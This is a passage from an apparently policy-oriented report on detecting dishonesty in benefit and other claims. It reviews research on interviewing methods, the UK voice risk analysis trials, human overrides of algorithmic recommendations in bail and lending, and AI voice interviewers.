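Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why do lie-catchers fail?*, tested two explanations for these results. People may look for the wrong signs, or there may be few valid signs to find. *Research on Non-verbal Signs of Lies and Deceit* makes a strong case for the second, arguing that after several decades and a very large number of studies, researchers should have found a reliable non-verbal sign of lying if one existed, and they haven't. If that is right, an agency can't solve the problem by teaching its staff to watch for fidgeting.

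### Questions that produce something to check

A question helps detect fraud if honest and dishonest people tend to answer it differently, or if someone can check the answer. Michigan's question about whether claimants had intentionally lied met neither condition. Three interviewing methods are designed to meet at least one of them.

One method is to ask questions that a liar won't have prepared for. Suppose a man claims housing benefit as a lodger, and the agency suspects that his landlady is really his partner. If they are lying, they will have agreed on the rent and the date he moved in, but they are less likely to have agreed on who last called a plumber or where he keeps his food. An interviewer can ask them separately and compare the answers. But honest people also forget such things, and a real lodger may never have noticed the plumber.

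The second method is to hold back evidence until the person has given an account. Say payroll data show that a claimant worked in a warehouse in March. If the interviewer starts by showing her the record, she can invent a story to fit it, for example that the money was late pay for work in January. If the interviewer first asks what work she did that spring, an honest claimant will probably mention the warehouse, and a liar who doesn't know about the record may deny having worked at all.

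An agency can hold back evidence at first and still respect the principle in *Goldberg* that people need to know the case against them. It can ask for the claimant's account, then show them the record and invite an explanation before it decides anything. Inviting an explanation matters because a claimant who denied working may have forgotten two shifts, or the record may belong to someone else with the same name.

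The third method is to count the details that somebody could verify. A liar who expects the investigator to check has a reason to stay vague. Suppose two people make insurance claims for burglaries that they say happened while they were out. One says he went for a long walk alone. The other says she had lunch with a named friend and paid by card. The second account gives the insurer more to check, but plenty of honest people go for walks alone, and a dishonest claimant could have had a real lunch and invented the burglary. The insurer learns more by checking the details that bear on the loss than by counting every verifiable detail.

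Some interviewers ask people to tell their story backwards, on the theory that this is harder for liars. *A reverse order interview does not aid deception detection regarding intentions* found that this didn't help observers judge whether people were telling the truth about their plans. In one experiment, the observers did worse than chance. The paper cites two earlier studies in which observers made this kind of judgment with accuracy of 70% or more, but one of them used only two observers.

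### A trial in airports

In *Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, Ormerod and Dando (2015) tested a method in which working security agents ask passengers unexpected questions. Agents usually look for suspicious signs, such as sweating, agitation or unsuitable clothes. With the new method, Controlled Cognitive Engagement, they talk briefly with a passenger and then test whether the passenger knows things that should be familiar to someone telling the truth. For example, an agent might ask a passenger who says she teaches chemistry in Leeds which exam board her school uses.

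Dando (2014) explains that deceptive passengers couldn't rely on a prepared script because they couldn't predict the questions, while honest passengers could quickly satisfy the agent. Agents using the new method also spoke almost 75% less than those looking for suspicious signs, so passengers presumably did more of the talking.

The randomised trial took place in international airports, and the agents did not know which passengers were mock passengers travelling under a false account. Agents using the new method detected 66% of the mock passengers, compared with less than 5% for agents looking for suspicious signs.

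The difference is large, and unlike in the reviews of benefit decisions, the researchers knew who was lying. However, some of the gap could reflect how willing the agents were to stop people. Laboratory participants generally have to judge every statement, but an airport agent can let almost everyone through. An agent who hardly ever challenges passengers will detect few liars, even if the agent is good at spotting them.

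A detection rate should be read together with the false alarm rate, especially where liars are rare. Suppose that one passenger in 1,000 is lying, and that agents stop 66% of the liars and 1% of the honest passengers. Among 100,000 passengers, they will stop 66 liars and 999 honest people. That may be acceptable at an airport, where an honest person loses a few minutes to more questions or a bag search. It would be much worse if a benefits agency stopped payments to all 1,065 people.

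The 66% might also be lower for benefit claims. A mock passenger has to maintain a false account of who they are or why they are travelling, so many questions could expose it. A claimant with an undeclared cleaning job has to hide only that job, and may be telling the truth about her rent, children and health. Honest passengers also talk about a trip they are taking that day, whereas Michigan asked people about weeks of work up to six years earlier.

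Ormerod and Dando also have a commercial interest, since a company markets the method for them. A trial by other researchers in a benefits office would therefore be very useful, and it could use the design of the airport study. Some volunteers would answer truthfully about their real circumstances, others would conceal a job or a partner, and the interviewers would not know which were which. The trial would measure how often interviewers missed fraud and how often they suspected honest people.

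### Voice analysis in British councils

British councils tried using software to identify callers who might be lying. The software, called voice risk analysis, was supposed to detect changes in a caller's voice that indicate stress. The trials began in the London borough of Harrow in May 2007 and later expanded to 24 councils, mostly for housing benefit and council tax benefit.

*Voice Risk Analysis Pilots* (Adams, Oldfield and colleagues, 2010) describes how the calls worked in four areas. Claimants still filled in the usual paper form. An operator then telephoned them and asked about uncontroversial facts, such as their name, so that the software could establish how their voice normally sounded. The operator then followed a fixed script about income, savings and other circumstances. If the software detected a risk that an answer was untrue, the operator heard a beep, but was supposed to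 continue with the script without challenging the answer or asking for more detail.

After the call, the operator rated the claimant as low or high risk based on the beeps, behaviour such as nervous laughter, and their own experience. Councils fast-tracked low-risk claims. High-risk claimants might face a second call, a request for documents or a home visit.

The councils mostly left out students, self-employed people and those renting from a friend or relative, because their claims were too complicated for the script. A good interviewer might have the most to ask these people. The councils also excluded many people with poor English, learning disabilities or mental health problems, so the results are little evidence of how the system would have treated them.

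The DWP, the benefits department, evaluated 23 trials. *Capita still peddling pseudoscience to local authorities*, a highly critical Ministry of Truth blog post, quotes the results and adds data from a freedom of information request.

| Type of call | Trials | Strong positive result | Weak positive result | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New claims | 9 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Reviews of existing claims | 12 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
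| Changes of circumstances | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Newspapers reported that five of the 23 trials had succeeded, which is the number with a strong positive result.

To test the ratings, councils checked a random sample of low-risk claimants as well as those rated high risk. Across all the trials, 51% of the high-risk ratings proved right, according to Ministry of Truth. Of the more than 5,600 low-risk claimants checked, just over one in five had been overpaid. The post describes the claimants wrongly rated high risk as honest and the overpaid low-risk claimants as having given false information, but people can also be overpaid by mistake.

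On these figures, the high-risk rating seems to have helped predict overpayments, which were more than twice as common in that group. But in the second phase, councils fully investigated only 1,634 high-risk claimants and did not follow up another 1,390, in many cases because staff thought they were obviously genuine. If 51% of those investigated were overpaid and none of the others were, the share for all high-risk claimants falls to about 28%, not much above the share for low-risk claimants.

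The results also varied widely between sites. At the best site, more than 90% of high-risk ratings were right, compared with 10% to 15% at the worst. In a Nottingham job centre, 37% of the people the system first identified as lying were in fact lying, according to Golding (2009), in *Job centres to scrap lie detector tests for benefit claimants*.

These percentages describe the people the system suspected. For missed fraud, the number of overpaid claimants it failed to suspect matters more. In the first trial in Lambeth, checks found 192 claimants with overpayments, and the system had rated only 29 of them as high risk. In Harrow, it had rated 16 of 90 as high risk. Both councils would therefore have fast-tracked more than four-fifths of the overpaid claimants they found. If they checked only a sample of low-risk claims, they would probably have fast-tracked others they didn't find.

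Harrow had presented its results much more favourably. TechRadar's *Voice recognition scheme traps benefit scammers* reported early figures of 119 high-risk claimants, 43 of them wrongly paid, and savings of £336,711. One council estimate, £420,000, assumed that all 132 people who refused to complete the assessment would otherwise have cheated. By March 2009 the reported saving was £110,000.

### Why the department dropped it

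The voice analysis trials cost £2.16 million and provided data from 45,000 calls for the evaluation, according to The Irish Times' *UK drops lie detector plans for welfare cheats*. A spokeswoman said in 2010 that the technology was not very good value for money. The Department for Work and Pensions said in *Freedom of Information request 3039/2011* (2011) that it could not conclude that voice analysis "worked effectively and consistently in a benefits environment".

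The trials never compared the same script with and without the software, so they can't show which part caused any success. Staff thought talking by telephone helped most, followed by the script, the caller's behaviour and the beeps. One operator in Coventry told Adams and colleagues that the system beeped at the wind, the television and the operator's own voice. Hiding the beeps from the operator in a random half of the calls would have shown whether the beeps helped.

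A consultant speaking for DigiLog, the company licensed to sell the technology in Britain, replied that the department had not said it didn't work, according to Exile on Moan Street's *Government abandons lie detector tests for catching benefit cheats* (2010), which reposts a newspaper report. That was strictly true of the evaluation. But two Swedish researchers, Anders Eriksson and Francisco Lacerda, had examined the technology in 2007. They placed it "at the astrology end of the validity spectrum" and found no scientific evidence for the manufacturer's claims.

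The department left councils free to use the software, and some did. In 2014, 24 of 200 councils confirmed that they had used or were considering it, according to Left Foot Forward's *Three things you should know about benefit fraud lie detector tests* (2014).

A useless lie detector could still reduce fraud if people believed it worked. Ministry of Truth suggests that this deterrent effect may be the system's only real effect. It was probably small in the four areas that Adams and colleagues studied, because hardly any of the claimants they interviewed realised that anyone was analysing their voice. The announcement at the start of the call referred only to "techniques and technology" for preventing fraud, and several people admitted they hadn't really listened.

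Asking people directly may have had more effect. Near the end of the script, operators asked claimants whether they wanted to add or change anything, and staff said some then mentioned things they had left out. One operator recalled people saying they had forgotten to mention another £10,000. As with the extra earnings that Utah's food-assistance applicants disclosed in interviews, operators got this information by asking for it, without having to detect a lie.

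### Honest people who seem dishonest

A man in Aberdeen with depression and anxiety agreed to a voice-analysis call because he thought it would be quicker. He told Adams and colleagues that his claim was completely legitimate but he had felt nervous throughout. The council still rated him low risk. We don't know what happened to similar people who were rated high risk, because the researchers couldn't interview anyone in that group or anyone who had given up on the call.

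Some claimants may have lost benefits without anyone deciding that they were lying. Claimants who broke off the call had 28 days to send information before the council cancelled their claim. In Barking and Dagenham, high-risk claimants had to ring back within 24 hours, or respond to a later letter, to keep their claim. Staff in Coventry said that often the people who worried them most didn't ring back. They took this as a sign that the process was keeping bad claims out, but honest people might also not ring back if they were frightened.

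Any method that relies on signs of stress can flag honest people who are afraid. The Conversation's *Sounding like a liar doesn't make you a benefits cheat* explains that measuring stress isn't the same as measuring deception. A claimant who needs the money for rent has good reason to sound worried.

People who express themselves badly also risk being judged liars by a human reviewer. Hartwig and Bond found a strong correlation, 0.59, between how incompetent a speaker seemed and how often others judged the speaker to be lying. Someone who hesitates over an English word, contradicts herself about a date or loses track of the question can easily seem incompetent.

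A second interviewer may not correct the first one's mistake. *It's the deceiver, not the receiver* reports experiments in which judges watched videos of the same ten speakers. The judges did not differ reliably in skill, but the speakers differed consistently in how believable they were. An honest claimant who seems shifty to one official may therefore seem shifty to the next, so the two officials may agree and both be wrong.

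Asking for details avoids some of these problems but makes memory more important. A claimant who can't say which weeks she worked two years ago may be hiding something, or may have had several short jobs. The interviewer can let her look at her bank statements before answering, or give her a few days to find out. This also gives a liar time to prepare, so it makes sense to start with questions an honest person should be able to answer without looking anything up. When someone has trouble with the language, an interpreter is better than an exemption that leaves the person to cope with a long form. Some staff in the voice-analysis trials conducted interviews in Spanish and Punjabi.

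### Checking before refusing

An agency can limit the damage from bad judgments about honesty by using them only to decide what to check. In the earlier example, an interviewer suspects 47 of 100 liars and 351 of 900 honest people. Suppose the agency compares those 398 people's answers with employers' records, and that this exposes 80% of the liars among them and wrongly implicates 2% of the honest people.

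| What the agency does | Liars caught, out of 100 | Honest people refused, out of 900 |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses everyone who seems dishonest | 47 | 351 |
| Checks everyone who seems dishonest | 38 | 7 |
| Checks 398 people at random | 32 | 7 |

Checking everyone under suspicion catches fewer liars than refusing them all, but prevents nearly all the wrongful denials. It catches 38 liars, but a random check of the same size would have caught 32, so the interviewer's impressions add only six. Questions that separate liars from honest people better than demeanour does would add more. They can also help the agency decide where to look, for example by getting the name of an employer it didn't know about.

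These numbers depend on two conditions. The agency has to do the check itself or make it easy for the claimant, because otherwise an honest person who can't produce an old payslip would count as a liar. It also has to treat a missed call as a failure to reach someone rather than a reason to deny the claim. If 20% of the 351 honest people under suspicion don't respond and the agency denies their claims, that adds about 70 wrongful denials, ten times as many as the check itself causes.

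Some lies are hard to check against records. HMRC could at least compare what parents said by telephone with school records, but undeclared work such as cleaning for cash may leave no record. If records expose only 20% of the liars under suspicion, the agency will catch nine of the 100. If it refuses people on suspicion alone, most of the people it refuses will be honest.

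## Whether reviewers use what they learn

A reviewer can ask the right question, learn the decisive fact and still make the wrong decision. For example, some American tax examiners rejected documents that the IRS later accepted. Iakovlev and Liang's model excludes this problem by assuming that evaluators draw the correct conclusion from whatever they know.

Researchers can test whether reviewers use what they learn by giving them an algorithm's score, letting them override it, and comparing the results with what the algorithm would have done alone. In most of these studies the reviewers questioned nobody, though some had a fuller file than the algorithm used. If the reviewers had no extra information, the study can measure the errors that human judgment adds, but not the value of questioning people.

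### Bail judges with a fuller file

In a large mid-Atlantic US city, bail judges have to release most defendants before trial while limiting how many miss a court date or are arrested again. A risk tool scores each defendant from 1 to 6 for each risk and recommends release or detention. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain.

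The judges had a report with facts that the tool did not use, such as whether the defendant was homeless, the exact charge, and any concerns that pretrial staff had noted. Some of this may have come from interviews, which the city held in person until the pandemic. But the judges generally decided from the report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes, and they typically asked the defendant nothing, so the process was close to a paper review.

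Nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have come to court. Angelova and colleagues dealt with this by comparing each judge with the tool at that judge's own release rate. If a judge released 83% of defendants, they estimated what would have happened if the court had instead released the 83% with the lowest risk scores. Defendants are assigned to judges more or less at random, so the researchers could estimate the missing outcomes partly from the results of lenient judges, who released nearly everyone with such scores.

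By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the tool, and 69% did worse than if they had chosen whom to release at random. On average, the misconduct rate among released defendants was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the tool. If judges release 830 of 1,000 defendants, they release about 20 more people who go on to miss court or face arrest than the tool would. Because the comparison holds the release rate fixed, they also detain about 20 more people who would have done neither.

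The share of judges who did worse depends on the estimates for people who stayed in jail. Without assumptions about those people, the share could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. A more cautious version of the estimate, which still uses the lenient judges, gives at least 87%.

The other 10% of judges did better than the tool. Angelova and colleagues found that more and less skilled judges treated the facts in the score almost identically, so the difference probably came from how they used other information. The less skilled judges were harsher on people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, which hardly predicted misconduct. They were more lenient than the skilled judges when staff had noted a serious concern about someone, which did predict misconduct. In a survey, they also gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the skilled judges gave more to mental health,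 drug use and money.

The less skilled judges also reacted to things unrelated to the defendant before them. After they heard the case of someone accused of committing a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the skilled judges' rate barely changed.

### Loan officers who interview the borrower

A Chinese company that lends to small businesses comes closer to testing what questioning adds. It relied on loan officers until 2020 and then on software alone. In mid-2023 it brought officers back, partly because a new cap on interest rates stopped it from charging risky borrowers more. Its AI now analyses over 20,000 variables and recommends whether to lend, how much, for how long and at what rate. A randomly chosen officer then talks online for about half an hour with the applicant and the employee who handled the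 application, makes the final decision and writes down the reasons.

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The AI had recommended refusing about 61% of them. The loans earned an average of 13,153 yuan each, compared with an estimated 12,109 yuan on the AI's terms. But the officers' changes reduced the profit on 43% of the loans.

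The officers' notes record what they learned. One borrower's debts had risen because of work on the family home, since finished. Another expected a legal dispute to end within a month or two. Chen and colleagues sorted the notes by topic and examined when officers improved most on the AI's decisions. The table gives the differences as a percentage of the amount lent, some calculated from the study's effect sizes.

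| Circumstances of the loan | Officer's contribution to profit, compared with other loans |
|---|---|
| Notes mention support from the borrower's family | +0.46 |
| Notes explain a lawsuit or unusual cash flow | +0.44 |
| Notes discuss the prospects of the business | +0.22 |
| Officer approved it in the busiest hours of the day | −0.23 |
| Officer asked for information the AI had already processed | −0.48 |
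| Officer was behind colleagues in number of approvals | −0.70 |
| Officer and borrower came from the same place | −1.00 |
| Borrower also had loans from other lenders | −1.47 |

On a loan of 100,000 yuan, a borrower's explanation of a lawsuit or cash-flow problem is associated with about 440 yuan of extra profit, which suggests the conversations were useful. But talking to people also gives reviewers reasons to favour them, and a home town shared by reviewer and borrower is associated with a loss more than twice as large.

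These are correlations, and the estimate of what the AI would have earned is debatable. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, a discussion of the study, Liu (2026) objects that the estimate assumes the same risk of default under the AI's terms as under the officer's. If the AI would have lent 100,000 yuan and the officer lends 200,000, more than the borrower can repay, the calculation assumes the borrower would have defaulted on the smaller loan too. Officers lent about a quarter more than the AI recommended, on average, so this assumption could hide the harm from their worst decisions and make larger loans look better than they were.

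The study also can't count either type of error. Chinese privacy law prevents the company from keeping data on applicants it rejected, so the data omit anyone whom an officer wrongly refused after an awkward interview. Very few borrowers failed to repay the principal, but some may have repaid loans they couldn't afford, because the company may press a late borrower's relatives and business contacts, and China has no personal bankruptcy. The high repayment rate therefore doesn't establish that the officers were right to approve so many loans that the AI would have refused.

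### Experiments in letting lenders disagree

Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, ran a randomised experiment with 428 companies that sold to other businesses on credit and relied on a credit-scoring firm to judge the risk. Half got a slider to raise or lower a customer's recommended credit limit, using their expertise and private information. Their customers' later payments and credit scores improved more than those of the other companies' customers. However, the improvement in credit risk came entirely from private firms with no public accounts or social media.

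Those are the customers about whom a supplier is most likely to know something that software can't find. But *Technology is changing lending*, a critique of the experiment, points out that suppliers departed most from the recommendations for newer customers, whom they had had less time to get to know. Where several suppliers competed for a customer, the slider increased both credit risk and sales, so some suppliers may have knowingly accepted the risk. The results are averages over each supplier's customers, so they don't show how many good customers the scores had undervalued and how many bad ones they had overvalued.

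In *The Power of Disagreement*, Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025) varied how much information people evaluating loan applications had about the applicant, and whether they saw the reasons for the algorithm's recommendation. People and the algorithm together made better decisions than either did alone.

Lu explained in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* that the gain came from a small number of cases. Evaluators who saw the algorithm's reasons were better at choosing when to disagree with it, especially when the factors it highlighted seemed to contradict each other, though they did not disagree much more often. They wrongly rejected fewer applicants without approving significantly more who later defaulted. Evaluators who disagreed too often made the decisions worse.

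In a related experiment at a microloan company, Lu and Zhang found that evaluators did much better when they had both a large amount of information and the machine's explanations (*1 + 1 > 2?*).

The reasons for a recommendation matter even more to a reviewer who can ask questions. Suppose software flags a parent's childcare claim because the nursery reported fewer hours than the parent did. A reviewer who knows this can ask both about the hours, and may learn that the child changed nurseries in March. A reviewer who sees only "high risk" doesn't know what to ask about, so the safe course is to request every contract, invoice and bank statement. The parent may then lose the money over a missing signature that had nothing to do with the flag.

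### When the reviewer knows nothing extra

In Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop*, Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova describe an experiment with 292 students at ETH, a technical university. The students used short personal profiles to predict how well other people had done in a maths test. They could get help from a statistical model or from other people's estimates. Sele and Chugunova chose human estimates that closely matched the model's, so both sources were equally accurate.

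When students had to accept the model's estimate unchanged, 66% chose to use the model. Letting them adjust the estimate raised that share by 7 percentage points, but their adjustments made the predictions less accurate. They adjusted badly wrong estimates less often than nearly right ones, and when they did, they tended to make smaller changes.

This is a warning against adding a human reviewer for appearances, since doing so made people more willing to use the software but made the results worse. The study provides little evidence about questioning, because the students had no private information and couldn't ask for any. They had no good way to tell which estimates were badly wrong, whereas a bank adviser who hears about a severance payment and a pension has clear evidence that the income figure is wrong and roughly how far off it is. The students also predicted test scores rather than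 accepting or refusing anyone, so their mistakes can't be divided into wrongful denials and wrongful awards.

People don't necessarily do best on complicated cases either. *Rise of the Machines* reports a randomised experiment in car lending that compared an algorithm with human underwriters, with no overriding. The algorithm's loans made 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate. The underwriters did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but worse on complex ones. In the Chinese study, too, officers did especially badly with borrowers who had several other loans. A person has little to add to such a case if the software already has all the facts, and may be more useful in a simple case that could go wrong because one fact is missing.

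### How people misjudge what they know

Reviewers often give their own opinion the same weight whether or not they know something the algorithm doesn't. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* reports an online experiment in which people predicted demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help. They tended to average their own prediction and the algorithm's with the same weights each time, which increased their prediction errors by 20% to 61%.

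Suppose a lender approves anyone with at least a 60% chance of repaying. The software gives one applicant 40%, but the loan officer has learned in an interview that the applicant's pension starts next year, and correctly estimates 70%. The software also gives a second applicant 40%, which is correct, but the officer has no extra information and guesses 80%. If the officer always averages the two estimates, the first applicant gets 55% and the second gets 60%. The officer therefore refuses the applicant who meets the threshold and approves the one who doesn't, despite having learned about the pension.

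Reviewers can also count the same fact twice. Suppose 10% of claimants are cheating, and the odds are three times as high for people who have moved house three times in a year. Software that takes the moves into account will put such a claimant's risk at 25%. If a reviewer sees that figure, notices the moves in the file and triples the odds again, the risk will appear to be 50%. Asking the claimant whether she moved three times won't help, because the score already includes the moves. Asking why she moved might help, if the council had placed her in a series of temporary homes and can confirm it.

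Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, ran an experiment with 227 radiologists and 324 patient cases. The radiologists looked at the same X-rays as the AI, and the experiment varied whether they also saw the AI's prediction, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The AI's predictions did not improve their performance on average, but the clinical history, which the AI did not have, did. This suggests that skilled people can use a new fact even when they make poor use of a second opinion, which is encouraging for questioning.

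Other reviewers defer to the score. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation. A recommendation of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. Albright thinks the recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge. A judge who follows a recommendation to release someone presumably gets less of the blame if the release goes badly.

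The same motive can make judges harsher. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before the vote, judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain, with little change in misconduct. A benefits official could face similar pressure, since paying a flagged claimant who turns out to be cheating may cause a scandal, whereas refusing an honest one usually doesn't.

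Reviewers could defer more to software as it gets better. In the formal model in Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, people make less effort as the AI improves, because their effort is less likely to matter. A human reviewer working with a very good algorithm can therefore produce worse results than one working with a slightly weaker algorithm. Reviewers who expect the software to be right may not bother to call the claimant.

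Time pressure has a similar effect. The Chinese lender showed every officer's progress in real time on a large screen, and officers who had fallen behind made less profitable changes. These officers were under pressure to approve loans, but officials whose managers count closed cases might refuse people who take too long to explain themselves.

Some reviewers lack the authority to act on what they know. In the bail study, pretrial staff could recommend an override only in certain situations and with a supervisor's approval. They recommended one in about 8% of cases, almost always to recommend detention. Staff who learned a fact in the defendant's favour would rarely have recommended an override because of it. European law gives organisations some reason to avoid such arrangements. Züger and colleagues explain that the EU's Court of Justice held in its Schufa decision that a decision still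 counts as solely automated if the person making it "draws strongly" on the software's output.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

Telling people which facts the algorithm uses seems to help. In the product experiments, this reduced prediction errors by 25%, even though people still couldn't see how the algorithm combined the facts. Encouraging them to adjust its prediction only to account for information it lacked reduced errors by 34%. The participants predicted sales and had no dishonest claimants to deal with, so the figures may not apply to benefits decisions. But a list of the data the software uses would also help reviewers decide what to ask. In HMRC's child benefit pilot, a note that the travel data covered only flights would have given reviewers a reason to ask whether the claimant came home by ferry.

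The wording of the request to the reviewer also matters. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* proposes asking people how much the algorithm should adjust its forecast for what only they know, rather than asking for their own forecast. It proves, in simplified models, that this makes predictions more accurate when human judgment contains random error. In the lending example, the officer would add 30 points for the first applicant's pension and nothing for the second applicant, and so decide both cases correctly. The officer still has to check that the pension exists and judge how much it is worth.

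Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, tested giving people less detailed AI scores. They asked 150 loan specialists to approve or refuse simplified versions of real applications, with a bonus of 10 cents for each correct decision. They randomly showed some specialists no AI score, some the exact score, and others only whether the score was above a cut-off of 30%, 50% or 70%. The theory predicted that the 50% cut-off would work best, and the specialists who saw it did best. They were 6 percentage points more accurate than those with no score, and 4 points more accurate and about 7% faster than those with the exact score. This accuracy measure gives equal weight to approving a bad loan and refusing a good one.

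The specialists had no useful information beyond the AI's, so the experiment shows that a simpler score can reduce noise, but not that it is best after an interview. If an officer who sees only "below 50%" learns something that should add 20 points, they can't tell whether the software's score was 45%, which would now be above 50%, or 5%, which would still be well below it.

Rewarding good decisions had mixed results at the Chinese lender. From July 2024 the company gave default rates as much weight as the number of approvals when it assessed officers. After that, notes about business prospects and family support were associated with larger gains, and shared home towns did less harm. But officers seem to have trusted the AI less when they should have relied on it, and tiredness and competition with colleagues did more damage. The company changed the policy for everyone at once, so something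 else could explain the differences.

An agency could also choose its reviewers more carefully. The bail judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for chance. Years of experience didn't predict skill, and former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the skilled group. Angelova and colleagues suggest learning from the best judges and limiting the discretion of the worst. A benefits agency could do the same if it assigned cases to reviewers at random and later found out the truth in a sample of cases, including refusals.

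The remaining option is to have people review only the cases where the software's confidence is low. Agarwal and Moehring (2025) found that people underuse AI predictions mainly because they are overconfident in their own information. The best policy in their study automates the cases where the AI's confidence is high and leaves the rest to people. That works if the AI's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy. It could fail for the people in this report whom questioning would help most, because software can assign very high confidence to a decision about a man with no recorded income or a mother with no recorded flight home.

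## Whether software can ask the questions

The German bank's rating system could not ask its customer about his severance payment, but language models can now hold a spoken conversation, choose each question based on the last answer and write down what the person said. Humans are therefore probably not the only ones who can elicit private information.

### A trial of AI job interviews

The best evidence comes from hiring. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports an experiment at a recruitment firm that finds customer-service staff in the Philippines for large American and European companies. Between March and June 2025, the firm randomly assigned 67,056 eligible applications to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Both kinds of interviewer followed the same guide of up to 14 topics, such as work experience and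 willingness to change shifts, and could tailor their follow-up questions. The voice agent disclosed at the start of the call that it was an AI. A human recruiter always reviewed the interview and the applicant's language and reasoning test, then decided whether to offer a job.

The table compares the applicants whom the firm assigned directly to one kind of interviewer. The last row is calculated from the others.

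| Outcome per 1,000 applications | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 87 | 97 |
| Started the job | 56 | 66 |
| Still employed after a month | 46 | 54 |
| Received an offer but not employed after a month | 41 | 43 |

AI interviews led to ten more offers per 1,000 applications, eight more people who lasted a month in the job, and only two more offers that failed. If recruiters had simply become more lenient, a larger share of the additional offers should have failed. In a revised version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that the productivity of the people hired did not fall. But a month in the job is a rough measure of a good decision, and the trial can't count wrongful refusals because nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have done.

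The transcripts suggest that the AI covered more topics, averaging 6.8 per interview compared with 5.5 for human recruiters. Half of the AI's interviews covered at least ten topics, compared with a quarter of the recruiters' interviews. Part of the gap arose because recruiters ended about a quarter of their interviews early, when the applicant failed some requirement such as living close enough, while only 7% of AI interviews ended that way. Stopping early saves time if the requirement is firm, but in a benefits interview the official might miss a later fact that explains the disqualifying answer.

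The better results may not be due entirely to the AI. Recruiters judged the human interviews they had conducted themselves, but they judged the AI interviews without ever having spoken to the applicant. They may judge people differently, and perhaps more carefully, from a recording. They took about twice as long to review the AI interviews, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. The firm could have isolated the effect of the AI by having a second recruiter judge the human interviews too.

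In 5% of the AI interviews the applicant refused to talk to a machine, and another 7% failed for technical reasons. The offer figures include these applicants, so the AI did better despite losing them. A recruitment firm can move on to the next applicant, but if a benefits agency made such an interview compulsory, about 12 claimants in 100 could face a procedural denial.

After the trial, Jabarian became an unpaid adviser to the firm. Jabarian is cautious about extending the result, and thinks that voice AI in its current form probably suits high-volume, structured roles best, according to Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*

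Another hiring experiment, *Better Together* (2025), compared an AI-led video interview with ordinary résumé screening, which is closer to comparing a conversation with a paper review. According to the summary by Human-AI Coevolution, 54% of the candidates chosen through the AI interview passed a final interview with a human, compared with 34% of those chosen from résumés. The AI tended to choose younger people with fewer credentials, whose strengths a résumé may not show. But the software also replaced the human who chose the candidates, so the conversation may not explain the whole difference.

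### What people tell a machine

People may find it easier to tell embarrassing facts to a machine than to a person. *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025) asked people about their finances, crime and violence, and most said they were at least as comfortable with an AI interviewer as with a human one. In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026), five of 15 people felt more comfortable or more willing to share because nobody was watching or judging them. A disability claimant who needs help with washing might describe that need more fully to a voice agent than to a stranger.

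These studies mostly report how people felt, but people who feel comfortable don't always give useful answers. Some of the 15 people gave shallower answers because they didn't feel the obligation they would feel to a human listener. When the bot asked several questions at once, people answered only the first.

Follow-up questions matter most for facts that people didn't think to mention. OpenResearch's *Can AI help surveys keep up with how people work today* describes a pilot survey about stress in which about 79% of respondents agreed to let an AI ask them follow-up questions. Many who first gave a one-word answer went on to explain how money trouble, caring for relatives, health and work affected one another. An official could need such an account to see that someone is exempt from a work requirement. But OpenResearch also found that fixed options capture some facts more efficiently, as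 Utah's online form may have done with housing costs.

There is much less evidence about facts that would cost the person money. Nobody in these surveys stood to lose a benefit by mentioning a cleaning job. Someone who doesn't feel judged might find it easier to admit to the job, but also easier to lie about it. In Utah, about one food-assistance applicant in 100 disclosed earnings because a human interviewed them, and an AI interviewer might lead more or fewer applicants to do so.

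People also tend to overshare with interview chatbots, as *Disclose with Care* (2026) confirmed in an experiment with 188 people on a sensitive topic. Letting participants revise the transcript afterwards with an AI's help reduced the personal identifiers in it without making the answers less useful for research. In *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026), almost all participants reported sharing more when a chatbot seemed empathic. A few used only text because they thought they would reveal too much in a spoken conversation.

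A benefit claimant who is chatting freely might mention a friend who often stays the night, and an investigator could read this as evidence of an undeclared partner. Letting claimants correct the transcript would help honest people explain such remarks. A dishonest claimant could also delete an admission, so the agency would probably want to see both the original and the corrected transcript.

### What agencies use AI for

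Public agencies already use AI for tasks surrounding the interview. Britain's benefits department is testing a model that helps choose which Universal Credit claims to review, but says staff will make all the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). Several American states use AI to flag possible errors in food-assistance cases, as Blake reports in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*. At the US Social Security Administration, call routing and voice recognition handled 40% of calls to the national number in fiscal year 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Social Security Administration Claims Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026).

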